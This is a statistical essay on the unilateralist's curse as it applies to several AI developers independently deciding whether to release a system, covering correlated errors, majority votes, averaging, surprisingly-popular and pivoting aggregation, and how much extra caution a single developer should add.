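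The general result is Slepian's inequality, which David Slepian proved in *One-Sided Barrier Problem* (1962). If normal variables become more correlated while their variances stay fixed, they are more likely to all fall on a given side of a line. Slepian proved this for a line at zero, and Palaisti proves it for any line in the common-factor model. For developers, this means that more correlated estimates are more likely to all fall below the go-ahead line, in which case nobody releases.

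The proof starts with a very small increase in the correlation between two developers' errors. The chance that everyone holds back then changes at a rate equal to the probability density of both developers' estimates lying exactly on the line, multiplied by the chance that all the remaining developers hold back given that those two are on the line. Neither factor can be negative, so the chance that everyone holds back cannot fall. Raising ρ raises the correlation for every pair at once, and the effects add up.

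The expected highest estimate also falls as ρ rises, because it depends on σ_e and not on the total error. For five developers, it drops from +0.16 at ρ = 0 to −0.18 at ρ = 0.5 and −0.63 at ρ = 0.9. *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors* likewise interprets Slepian's result to mean that the maximum of normal variables tends to be larger when they are less correlated.

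Higher correlation also makes a group more likely to miss a good system, and it weakens any safeguard, such as a vote, that relies on some developers noticing what others have missed. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies chains of automated decisions and shows that positive dependence helps when a single failure ruins the outcome, but hurts when every component must fail to ruin it. The chance that all five developers approve a system worth −1 is about 0.01% at ρ = 0, 1.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 15.9% at ρ = 1. By symmetry, these are also the chances that all five reject a system worth +1.

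The fall from 57.8% to 41.4% also depends on the assumption that one release does all the harm. The average number of developers who go ahead is 0.79 at every value of ρ, so if each release did the same additional damage, the correlation would not change the expected total harm. The first assumption suits downloadable weights, which anyone can copy after a single release. It suits a hosted model less well, because five companies offering a dangerous service may reach more users than one.

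### Adding bias is different from converting noise

High correlation among developers' errors could be good or bad news, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose five developers replace their own safety tests with a common one. If the common test is as inaccurate as the old ones but no more prone to making systems look safe, some private noise becomes shared bias, and a harmful release becomes less likely. If the common test also tends to make systems look safer than they are, it adds a fixed bias. At ρ = 0.5, a fixed optimism of about 0.35 is enough to bring the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead back up to 57.8%.

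The developers could also add a random shared error while keeping all their private noise, for example by all consulting the same unreliable forecast in addition to doing their own work. Suppose this error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ_e is still 1. Then ρ is again 0.5, but the total error is larger. For a system worth −1, the chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead falls slightly, from 57.8% to 55.1%. For a system worth −2, it more than doubles, from 10.9% to 24.2%.

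Whether new shared error raises or lowers the chance of a release depends on how likely the release already was. When a release is already likely, an optimistic draw of b cannot raise the chance much, but a pessimistic draw can lower it a lot. When a release is unlikely, the reverse is true. New shared error is therefore most dangerous for the most harmful systems, which a group would otherwise reliably reject.

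### Repeated releases

Developers face a series of decisions, and some errors carry over from one to the next. A developer's private noise is partly new each time, because each model has its own tests and evaluators, but some of it may come from a lasting view within the company. Shared bias can persist for years if it comes from methods or habits of thought that developers have in common.

Suppose five developers consider four systems in succession, each worth −1, with a total error of 1 each time.

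| Error correlation ρ | What persists through all four decisions | Chance of at least one harmful release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 96.8% |
| 0 | Half the variance of each developer's private noise | 90.3% |
| 0 | All private noise | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 88.2% |
| 0.5 | Shared bias only | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | Everything | 41.4% |

If private noise is drawn anew for each decision, five developers making four decisions each are as likely to produce at least one go-ahead as twenty developers making one each, which is why 96.8% and 65.4% also appear in the earlier table. So even with only five companies, private noise has many chances to cause a mistake if each company releases several models a year.

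When the errors persist across decisions, at least one harmful release becomes less likely, but the average number of harmful releases stays the same. At ρ = 0.5, four decisions lead to an average of 1.66 either way. Persistence changes how the releases cluster. With σ_e = 1, a group with a lasting bias of +0.5 would release about 8.4 out of ten systems worth −1, while a group with a lasting bias of −0.5 would release about 2.9. A group that doesn't know which bias it has faces either a long run of mistakes or relatively few, and further decisions will not average the bias away.

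Bostrom and colleagues argue in the working paper that even if people were irrational to back science and innovation as often as they did, the good results need not be surprising if the outcomes were correlated, because many separate gambles then amount to one. Similarly, a series of AI releases that turned out well may owe much to one favourable draw of a shared error, so it is weaker evidence of good judgment than the same number of independent successes.

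A persistent bias has one advantage over noise that is new each time, which developers cannot correct for in advance. If outcomes become known, developers can see the same error recur and correct for it.

### Where the calculation misleads

**Fat tails.** The normal curve makes very large errors extremely rare. Estimates of unprecedented risks may not behave that way, because a developer with a badly mistaken model of the danger can be wrong by a great deal. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard bell-shaped alternative with much fatter tails. Scaled to the same standard deviation of 1, with independent errors and five developers, it gives:

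| True value | Normal errors | Fat-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| −5 | about 1 in 700,000 | about 1 in 120 |

Fat tails make moderate mistakes less common, so the normal curve overstates the risk for mildly harmful systems. It understates the risk for very harmful ones, by a factor of several thousand at −5. A low percentage from the normal formula is therefore unreliable when the possible harm is extreme. Slepian's inequality also applies to normal errors and can fail for others. In the model used here, however, shared error still lowers the chance of a release compared with independent errors, if each developer's own chance of a mistake stays the same.

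If developers differ in accuracy, each needs its own σ in the formula, and the chance of a release is one minus the product of their separate chances of holding back. Suppose one developer has a standard deviation of 2 and the other four have 0.5, so that the average variance is still 1. For a system worth −1, the chance of a release is 36.9%, compared with 57.8% for five equal developers. For a system worth −3, it is 6.7%, ten times the figure for equal developers. Most of the risk comes from the noisy developer, who would release the system worth −1 in 30.9% of cases even if there were no other developers.

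*Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (Paes Leme, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for problems in auctions and machine learning. When the total variance is limited, variables with small variances contribute little to the expected maximum, however many of them there are. So a regulator would gain more by improving the least reliable developer than the rest. In the example, halving the noisy developer's standard deviation cuts the chance of a release from 36.9% to 23.3%, while making the other four perfectly accurate would only cut it to 30.9%.

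**Decisions and errors.** ρ is the correlation between developers' errors, which differs from the correlation between their yes-or-no decisions. If errors correlate at 0.5 and the system is worth −1, decisions correlate at only about 0.28. If someone calculated that 0.28 from a record of which developers approved which systems and used it as ρ, they would overstate the chance of a harmful release. Palaisti makes the same distinction for loans, where the correlation between defaults differs from the correlation between the underlying variables.

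N should include only developers that are able and free to go ahead. If two of the five lack the computing power for a particular system, the chance of a release falls from 57.8% to 40.4%. If an analyst instead counted all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the calculated chance would be 78.9%.

Counting every actor able to act can greatly overstate the chance that one will. In Armstrong's example, most cities could probably afford to start cooling the planet with sulfates, so a calculation based on ability alone makes it almost certain that one of them will. He thinks a city is very unlikely to do this over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries are used to settling such matters by international agreement.

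The formula also applies only if the developers decide separately. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the curse to frontier AI firms, describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a possible beginning of coordination, but one that falls far short of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators oversee one another's safety. Five developers that discuss their plans and then decide for themselves still count as five decision makers in the formula, though the discussion may raise ρ. They would count as one only if a joint decision bound them all.

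## What votes, averages and other deference rules can correct

The curse arises because the highest estimate determines the outcome, so the natural remedy is to make the decision another way. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who act for the common good and could each take or block a step alone. Under this principle, each person becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough that the curse should disappear if everyone did the same.

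Each developer can comply by requiring a higher estimate of a release's value before it goes ahead, which needs no contact with the others. Alternatively, a deference rule can hand the decision to the group or to one of its members. A developer can then remain convinced that a release would do good and still hold back because the group opposes it. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought."

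### Four ways to hand over the decision

The simplest rule gives the decision to one designated member. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the tallest person able to act goes ahead if they think it worthwhile, and nobody else acts. Height has nothing to do with good judgment, but the rule still removes the curse, because an arbitrary member's estimate is too high no more often than it is too low. When five developers consider a system worth −1, the chance of a wrong release drops to 15.9%, the same as for a lone developer. However, the rule ignores the other four estimates and doesn't protect the group if the designated member is badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues also think it very unlikely that people would accept such a rule.

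Under a majority vote, at least three of the five developers have to favour a release. This happens only if the middle estimate is above the go-ahead line, so one wild estimate can't decide the outcome by itself.

Developers could also share their data and reasoning and act on their best joint estimate. If their errors are independent and equally large, that estimate is the average of their individual estimates, as Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 working paper. An average uses more of the information in the estimates than a vote does, but one extreme estimate can distort it more easily. In the earlier example, with estimates from −2.1 to +0.2, the mean and the median were both −1.0. If the most hopeful developer had reported +6 instead, by mistake or to get its way, the median would have stayed the same, but the mean would have risen to +0.16 and the group would have released the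 system. Sharing information may also fail to produce agreement, because people who have seen all the same facts often still disagree. And when the dispute is about whether to reveal something dangerous, telling every other party may already do the harm.

The fourth rule is to follow existing laws and customs if the curse would disappear once everyone followed them. Customs can work without a law. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. Where no institution exists, the parties can create one. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the suspension until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines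 in February 1975.

Armstrong adds that international negotiations make the parties share information and estimates, so institutions built for other purposes also weaken the curse. But an institution can have the same bias as the people it is supposed to check. He gives the example of research that gives flu viruses new abilities. When critics raised the small chance of a disastrous escape, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities close to their own.

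How well this fourth rule works depends on whose judgment the institution relies on, so it has no single error rate. For the others, the chance of wrongly releasing a system worth −1 is as follows, when the total error has a standard deviation of 1 and the shared bias averages zero:

| Who decides | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five developers alone | 57.8% | 41.4% | 25.8% |
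| One designated member | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority of five | 3.1% | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| Average of five | 1.3% | 9.8% | 14.9% |
| Average of a very large group | 0% | 7.9% | 14.6% |

A vote removes nearly all of the danger if the developers' errors are independent. If the errors are mostly shared, a vote does little better than letting one randomly chosen developer decide, and most of its gain over letting each developer act alone comes from making one decision instead of five.

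Deference also makes developers more likely to reject a good system. By symmetry, the figures for the group rules are also the chances of wrongly rejecting a system worth +1. Five independent developers acting alone would all reject such a system about 0.01% of the time, while a majority vote would reject it 3.1% of the time.

All of this assumes that every developer complies. If errors are independent and one of five developers votes but then acts on its own judgment whatever the result, the chance of a wrong release rises from 3.1% to about 17%. If all five will leave the agreement whenever they want to release, the chance returns to 57.8%. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar case, in which one of five nations wants to vote on a geoengineering project but has already resolved to go ahead regardless. They think the other four might fairly exclude it, since it would influence their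 decisions without giving up any of its own freedom. They also think the threat of exclusion might encourage nations to comply.

### What an average leaves behind

The average of N estimates is

V + b + (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N)/N

Every estimate contains the same b, so averaging leaves it as it was. The private noises partly cancel out, and the variance of their average is σ_e²/N. The group's error therefore has variance

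σ_b² + σ_e²/N

and only the second term shrinks as the group grows. If the total variance is 1, the sum equals [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N, a standard formula that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to people's ratings of AI output. At ρ = 0.5, a lone developer's error variance is half shared and half private. Averaging five estimates cuts the private half to 0.1, but the total falls only to 0.6. With any number of developers it stays above 0.5.

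Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed this loss as a head count. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation, the formula, as Broomell and Budescu present it, is

effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

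Five developers are equivalent to 2.8 independent judges when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, to 1.7 when it is 0.5, and to 1.1 when it is 0.9. As the number of developers grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand developers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low."

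Solving the formula for group size gives the number of correlated developers needed to match a given number of independent judges. At ρ = 0.2, it takes six developers to match three independent judges and sixteen to match four, and no finite number can match five.

Researchers can test how well voting corrects errors by giving panels of AI judges thousands of questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli counted the answer given by most of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The first five supplied 90% of that. Kohli estimates that a majority of nine independent judges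 with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time, but the actual majority was right 72% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even when they could use the correct answers.

Lower correlation helps less than one might hope, because extra votes lose value quickly even at correlations that look modest. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and that sixteen judges were equivalent to only 4.7. These panels judged text, so their correlations can't be used to estimate ρ for developers.

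In one of Kohli's other tests, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Letting one designated member decide can therefore work better than a vote if the group knows who its best judge is. Kohli could identify the best model because Kohli had the correct answers, but developers deciding about an unprecedented system would have to rely on past performance.

A majority can also reflect very few independent judgments. A reader who commented on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* imagined a population in which 90% belong to one religion and take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. An action that the guru approves then looks multilateral, although it rests on one person's judgment. The remaining 10% look like unilateralists, even if they follow many different teachers and have all come to the same view. The reader advised people to "think unilaterally,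 act multilaterally", meaning that they should form their own views but combine many such views to make important choices.

### A jury that has seen misleading evidence

One reason for the ceiling is that developers may all be interpreting the same evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyzes this problem in a courtroom. Under Condorcet's theorem, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict, but this in effect requires each juror to bring new, independent evidence. Real jurors all see the same evidence, so adding more of them will not help if, for example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

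In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. The jurors' misreadings are independent, so the majority of a large jury almost always agrees with the ideal observer. But even the ideal observer is wrong when the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

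Suppose that a common set of safety tests points to the right conclusion 90% of the time, and that each developer interprets the results correctly 80% of the time. A lone developer then reaches the right conclusion 74% of the time, 72% by correctly reading good evidence and 2% by misreading misleading evidence. A majority vote among five developers is right about 85% of the time. Adding more developers cannot raise this above 90%, because they all rely on the same tests. Exceeding that limit would require better tests.

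Dietrich and List also show that even a unanimous verdict from an arbitrarily large jury may fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because unanimity shows only that the evidence is easy to interpret. If ten jurors acquit someone we know to be guilty, we should conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. Similarly, when all nine models on Kohli's panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same average accuracy should have been right about 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

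Earlier models of dependent jurors allowed for opinion leaders or schools of thought that influence many votes. In most of these models, a jury still approaches certainty of being right as it grows, though more slowly, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated. Bostrom and colleagues rely on such work when they note that some correlation does not harm majority voting. But if jurors share the same evidence, as developers who use the same tests may, adding jurors cannot correct for errors in that evidence.

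### When voting makes a mistake more likely

So far the shared bias has averaged zero. Suppose instead that every developer overrates every system by 1.5, with private noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Their estimates of a system worth −1 then average +0.5. A lone developer wrongly releases it 69% of the time, a majority vote of five 83% of the time and a majority vote of twenty-one about 97% of the time. With a very large number of voters, the majority almost always releases it. Averaging five estimates is worse than a vote of five, with wrongful release 87% of the time, because averaging removes more of the noise, and only the noise sometimes led developers to the right answer.

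With no rule, at least one of these five developers would go ahead 99.7% of the time, so a vote is still an improvement. But in this case, letting one arbitrarily designated member decide for the group works better than a vote.

A majority vote helps only if the shared bias is smaller than the safety margin, which is the distance from the true value to the go-ahead line. With a bias of 0.5 and a margin of 1, a lone developer is wrong 31% of the time, a majority of five 17% of the time, and a very large majority almost never. If the bias is also 1, a group of any odd size is wrong half the time. Voting makes a group more likely to choose whichever answer its members tend to give, so the same optimism can have little effect on a vote about a very dangerous system but lead the group to approve a moderately dangerous one.

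This also explains the 7.9% floor in the table. At ρ = 0.5, the random shared bias has a standard deviation of 0.71 and exceeds the margin of 1 in 7.9% of cases, which are exactly the cases where a very large group errs.

Bostrom and colleagues write that a majority vote will tend to reduce systematic bias provided that individual biases are "at least partially independent of one another." If one developer tends to be too optimistic and another too pessimistic, a vote reduces the effect of both biases, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the developers share.

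### Can any rule remove a shared bias?

A rule that uses only the developers' estimates can't correct a shared bias, because the bias doesn't show in them. It must treat a system worth −1 that everyone overrates by 1.5 the same as a system worth +0.5 that unbiased developers are judging. If a release required all five to agree, the chance of releasing the bad system would fall from 83% to 16%, but the good system would also be released only 16% of the time. To tell the two apart, the group needs information beyond the estimates.

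*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) compares methods of combining forecasts, using data from the same tournaments as *Bias, Information, Noise*. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. For untrained forecasters a month before the outcome, averaging their probabilities reduced noise, which improved the score by about 0.07. Averaging also added bias and discarded information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, because averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Converting the probabilities to an unbounded scale before averaging fixed this problem but did not change the forecasters' own bias.

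One of the methods that reduced bias was a Bayesian aggregator, a statistical procedure designed to separate noise from real differences in information. It typically pushes the average forecast away from a starting point, here 50%. The forecasters' estimates had been too close to 50%, so this reduced their bias, even though the procedure does not measure bias.

The same correction could be harmful for rare disasters. If developers put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, pushing that figure further from 50% would lower it. Pushing it away from a different number, for example the base rate of similar disasters, might avoid this, but the result would then depend on choosing the right base rate.

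Prediction markets reduced bias even more. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so anyone who spots a common mistake can profit by betting against it. This works only if some traders don't make the mistake and the question is settled while they can still collect their winnings, and many questions about AI catastrophe don't meet the second condition.

Recalibration, the most direct method, shifts and stretches the average forecast to fit how earlier forecasts turned out. When Satopää and colleagues combined it with two other adjustments, recalibration accounted for essentially all of the reduction in bias. They point out that bias can't be estimated from a single set of forecasts without outcomes. So a group can remove a shared bias only if it has a relevant track record or happens to guess the direction of its error correctly.

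### Asking developers what the others think

A deference rule can also use each developer's prediction of what the others will say. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. The method needs no track record, so it could apply to a one-off decision.

*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Suppose that 30% of people correctly answer west and expect only 15% of others to agree. The other 70% answer east and expect 90% to agree, which leaves 10% for west. The average prediction for west is therefore 11.5%. Because 30% chose it, west is more popular than predicted, and the method selects it even though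 most people answered east.

To apply the principle to a safety test, suppose that 90% of developers get a reassuring result when a system is safe and 70% when it is dangerous, and that the two possibilities are equally likely before testing. Each developer votes as its own result suggests, so most vote "safe" even when the system is dangerous. But a developer that knows these rates, and doesn't know whether the system is safe, will predict that the share of "safe" votes is between 70% and 90%. If the system is dangerous, these predictions average about 79%, but only 70% of developers vote "safe". Because that is fewer than predicted, the method correctly chooses "dangerous".

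For two possible states and two possible signals, the general condition in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) is that the average prediction must fall between the shares of people who would receive a given signal in each state. This holds if people understand how their evidence behaves in both states and answer honestly.

The condition fails if developers share a misunderstanding, such as overrating their tests in the same way. Suppose that a dangerous system still reassures 70% of developers, but they all believe that a dangerous system would reassure only 40%. Their predictions of the "safe" vote then average about 66%. Because the actual vote is higher, "safe" becomes the surprisingly popular answer and the method approves a dangerous system. Five developers are also too few for the method, since each vote changes the result by 20 percentage points and the gap that gave the right answer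 was only 9 points.

Results with real forecasts are mixed. For American football games, Rutchick and colleagues found that the method was right 51.4% of the time among all participants, compared with 53.9% for a simple majority vote. Among participants who scored well on a knowledge test, the method did slightly better than a majority vote, at 60.2% against 59.0%. For the 2018 US elections, it was right 82.7% of the time among high scorers, against 79.6% for a majority vote. Among participants who rated themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method did worse than a majority vote. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) reports stronger results for a related method, which beat the existing alternatives on a set of 500 yes-or-no problems.

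Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use the same kind of question for numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's. The average estimate gives too much weight to information that everyone has, because each person counts it again. The guesses lean even further towards that common information, because nobody knows what the others have learned privately. The method, called pivoting, therefore moves the average estimate further from the average guess, in its simplest form by the size of the gap between them.

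Suppose a large group evaluates a system whose true value is −1. A public test suggests +1, and private evidence is right on average. Everyone gives 60% of the weight to the public test and 40% to their own evidence, so the average estimate is +0.2, which would mean release. The average guess of what others estimate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.68, which is 0.48 above the average estimate. Simple pivoting subtracts this gap from the average estimate, giving −0.28, and the group rejects the system. If the group knew that private evidence had 40% of the weight, it could divide the gap by 0.4 before subtracting it and recover −1 exactly. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a more aggressive correction than simple pivoting.

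Pivoting works here because the private evidence was sound and people knew which evidence they shared. If developers all unknowingly add 1.5 to their estimates, and expect the others to think as they do, their average estimate and their average prediction of others' estimates both rise by 1.5. The gap between the two averages doesn't change, so pivoting can't remove the bias. Palley and Soll also found, in an experiment on estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, that the simple method helped most when the true figure was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%. Estimates of rare disasters are near 0%, where the method helped less.

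### Bringing in outsiders

A group can also reduce its bias by including people who do not share it. If developers have bias b and outsiders have bias b′, an average that gives outsiders weight w has a bias of (1 − w)b + wb′. In the earlier selection example, where the technology was worth −1, the developers overrated it by 1.53 and those who stayed out of the industry underrated it by 0.29. Weighting the two groups equally leaves a bias of 0.62, small enough for a large group to reject the technology. But if the outsiders rely on the developers' published tests and end up with the same bias, b′ equals b and the average has that bias whatever the weights.

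Bostrom and colleagues also see a moral case for a wider vote, since a few agents' actions may affect millions of people. But they add that outsiders may lack the relevant information, and giving it to them may be the step in dispute, as when a few experts know how to make HIV spread through the air. The experts could instead imagine how informed outsiders would vote, but the experts' own bias could influence the imagined votes.

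### When deference does harm

If a group is too pessimistic, its deference rules will block good systems. In the earlier case of five developers who underrate everything by 1.16, a majority vote would reject about 62% of systems worth +1, compared with 6% when each developer acts alone. In return, it would almost eliminate releases of systems worth −1, about 7% of which would be released without a vote.

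The main historical objection to the principle of conformity is that it may have required people to defer when they should not have. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have given in to the Catholic Church, and call this embarrassing for their argument. The published version keeps the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that a leak would do no good, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

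As already mentioned, Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse may have offset other pressures to conform and that the good results may have been luck. They add that we may remember unilateral successes better than failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. They also suggest that in Ellsberg's case a wider electorate might have reversed the result, since many people outside the government would have voted for the leak.

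They also suggest that the pressure to conform has weakened, at least in science, where people now win prizes for originality. If so, the curse does more harm today than in Galileo's time, and the past benefits of acting alone are a poor argument for continuing to do it. That reply depends on which way the group is biased now, which neither a vote nor an average of its estimates can reveal.

A further objection, found only in the working paper, is that the principle helps already powerful groups act together. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, where society is better off if the cartel falls apart whenever one boss loses patience. An agreement among five AI companies to release nothing without a majority could likewise help them cooperate against everyone else's interests.

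## How much caution one developer should add on its own

The rules in the previous section work only if other developers cooperate. A developer can require a higher estimate before going ahead without their cooperation, but it then has to work out how much higher.

### Reasoning from the decisive case

Suppose one of five developers values a release at +0.3. In the model, one release does all the harm or good, so this developer's choice matters only if the other four all hold back. If they do, they have probably judged the release harmful. The developer should therefore ask what the release is worth given its own mildly favourable estimate and four unfavourable ones that it hasn't seen. It can assume the others are holding back without checking, because otherwise its decision has no effect.

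Careful bidders avoid the winner's curse in the same way. They bid less than their own estimate suggests, a practice economists call bid shading, because winning would imply that the other bidders' estimates were probably lower.

To calculate the right amount of caution, we need a prior, a description of how good or bad such initiatives tend to be before anyone examines the evidence. Bostrom and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and give the agents' errors the same standard deviation. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above 0. If two agents can act, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. The same method gives a threshold of about 1.13 for five agents.

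These lines come from a simple condition. A developer whose estimate is exactly on the line T should expect the release to be worth nothing in the decisive case:

E[V | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T] = 0

If one of five developers estimates a value of 1.13, the best guess from that estimate alone is about 0.57, halfway between the estimate and the prior mean of zero, because the two are equally reliable. Learning that the other four estimates are all below 1.13 lowers the best guess to zero.

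If all five developers use this line, the chance that at least one releases a system worth −1 falls from 57.8% to about 8%, but they miss a system worth +1 about 5% of the time, up from almost never. A majority vote does better, with a 3.1% chance of each mistake, but the higher line achieves most of the improvement without any communication.

The right threshold also depends on how the others behave. If the other four release on any positive estimate, then their holding back means that all four estimates are negative, which is stronger evidence against release than four estimates below 1.13. The fifth developer should then require an estimate of about 3.3. A developer should therefore be more cautious when its rivals are less so, although its caution won't achieve much, because the other four will release a system worth −1 about half the time anyway.

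Armstrong objects that good advice for an individual can be a bad rule for society. Most entrepreneurs who pursue an idea that others think worthless will fail, but society may still benefit from their trying. He points out that courts, markets and universities are often designed to make use of people's biases and errors. His objection is good when a failed project mainly harms the person who tried it, but much weaker for a dangerous AI system, where the loss falls on everyone.

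### Why following one's own signal is not an equilibrium

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only agents who fail to consider the case in which their own choice decides the outcome. It takes its method from the jury model in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Each agent receives a favourable or unfavourable signal instead of a numerical estimate.

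Suppose a system is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five developers has a signal that is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that each goes ahead whenever its own signal is favourable. A developer with a favourable signal can then reason as follows:

1. Its choice matters only if the other four hold back.
2. They hold back only if all four of their signals are unfavourable.
3. One of those signals cancels its own favourable signal. Each of the remaining three makes harm three times as likely relative to benefit, so the odds are 27 to 1 that the system is harmful.
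4. The chance that the system is good is therefore only 1 in 28, or 3.6%, and the developer should hold back.

For n developers with signals of accuracy p, the chance that the system is good in the decisive case is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2))

This is below one half whenever there are at least three developers. Each developer would then do better by abandoning the rule of following its own signal, so the rule is not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no developer gains by changing only its own.

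Always holding back isn't an equilibrium either. If the others hold back regardless of their signals, a developer learns nothing from their restraint. If its own signal is favourable, it should then trust that signal and go ahead.

The essay's solution is for each developer with a favourable signal to choose at random whether to go ahead. The probability must make the others' restraint exactly as strong evidence against going ahead as the developer's own signal is for it. If signals are 75% accurate, that probability is about 15% with 15 developers and 43% with five.

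Randomizing helps a great deal, but serious errors remain. If 15 developers simply followed their signals, at least one would release a harmful system 98.7% of the time. In the equilibrium this falls to 43%. As the number of developers grows, the two error rates approach these limits, if both mistakes are equally costly:

- chance of releasing a harmful system: 1 − ((1 − p)/p)^((1 − p)/(2p − 1)), or 42% for p = 0.75;
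- chance of missing a good system: ((1 − p)/p)^(p/(2p − 1)), or 19% for p = 0.75.

A single designated developer would make each kind of mistake 25% of the time. If good and harmful systems are equally common, its overall error rate is also 25%, compared with 31% for a large group of perfectly rational developers acting separately. The essay recommends a majority vote instead.

The remaining error also depends on how bad a harmful release is compared with a missed opportunity. If a harmful release is 7/3 times as bad, the chance of one in a large group falls to 12%, but the group then misses 69% of good systems.

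These errors persist because no signal in the model is stronger than 75%. With normally distributed errors, developers can wait for an unusually favourable estimate instead of randomizing. The highest error also becomes more predictable as the group grows, with its standard deviation falling from 0.67 for five developers to 0.43 for a hundred. Larger groups therefore make fewer mistakes if everyone uses the right line, though the improvement is slow.

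### When the developers share an error

So far the errors have been independent. If they have a common part b that averages zero, the other developers' restraint is evidence about V + b, and only indirectly about V. The more of the error the developers share, the less a developer learns from the others' restraint that its own estimate hasn't already told it. For five developers with the same prior and a total error of 1, the best line falls as the error correlation ρ rises:

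| ρ | Best line | Harmful release (V = −1), line at 0 | Harmful release (V = −1), best line | Good system missed (V = +1), best line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 41% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 26% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

At ρ = 1, all five estimates are identical, so the others hold back exactly when the developer would hold back on its own estimate. It learns nothing more from them and needs no correction for their number. At ρ = 0.5, the higher line does nearly as well as a majority vote, which makes each kind of mistake 10.6% of the time.

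A developer could misuse this result by dismissing its rivals' caution on the grounds that everyone reads the same tests. If all five developers assume that ρ is 0.9 and set their line at 0.37, but their errors are independent, they will release a system worth −1 about 36% of the time instead of 8%.

A single value of ρ may also be too simple. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) allows errors to be more correlated for bad options than for good ones, and shows that unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence of quality. Similarly, if developers tend to become wrongly alarmed together about good systems, for example after the same frightening headline, their shared restraint could be weaker evidence of danger.

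### Correcting for shared bias

A developer that suspects a shared bias needs a different correction, which would apply even if it had no rivals. Let μ_b be the bias it expects, σ_b² the variance of the shared error around that expectation and σ_e² the variance of its private noise. If the prior has mean 0 and variance τ², the best guess of the true value given an estimate x is

E[V | x] = τ²(x − μ_b) / (τ² + σ_b² + σ_e²)

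The developer should subtract the expected bias from its estimate, then shrink the result towards the prior mean. It should shrink the result more when the estimate is less reliable.

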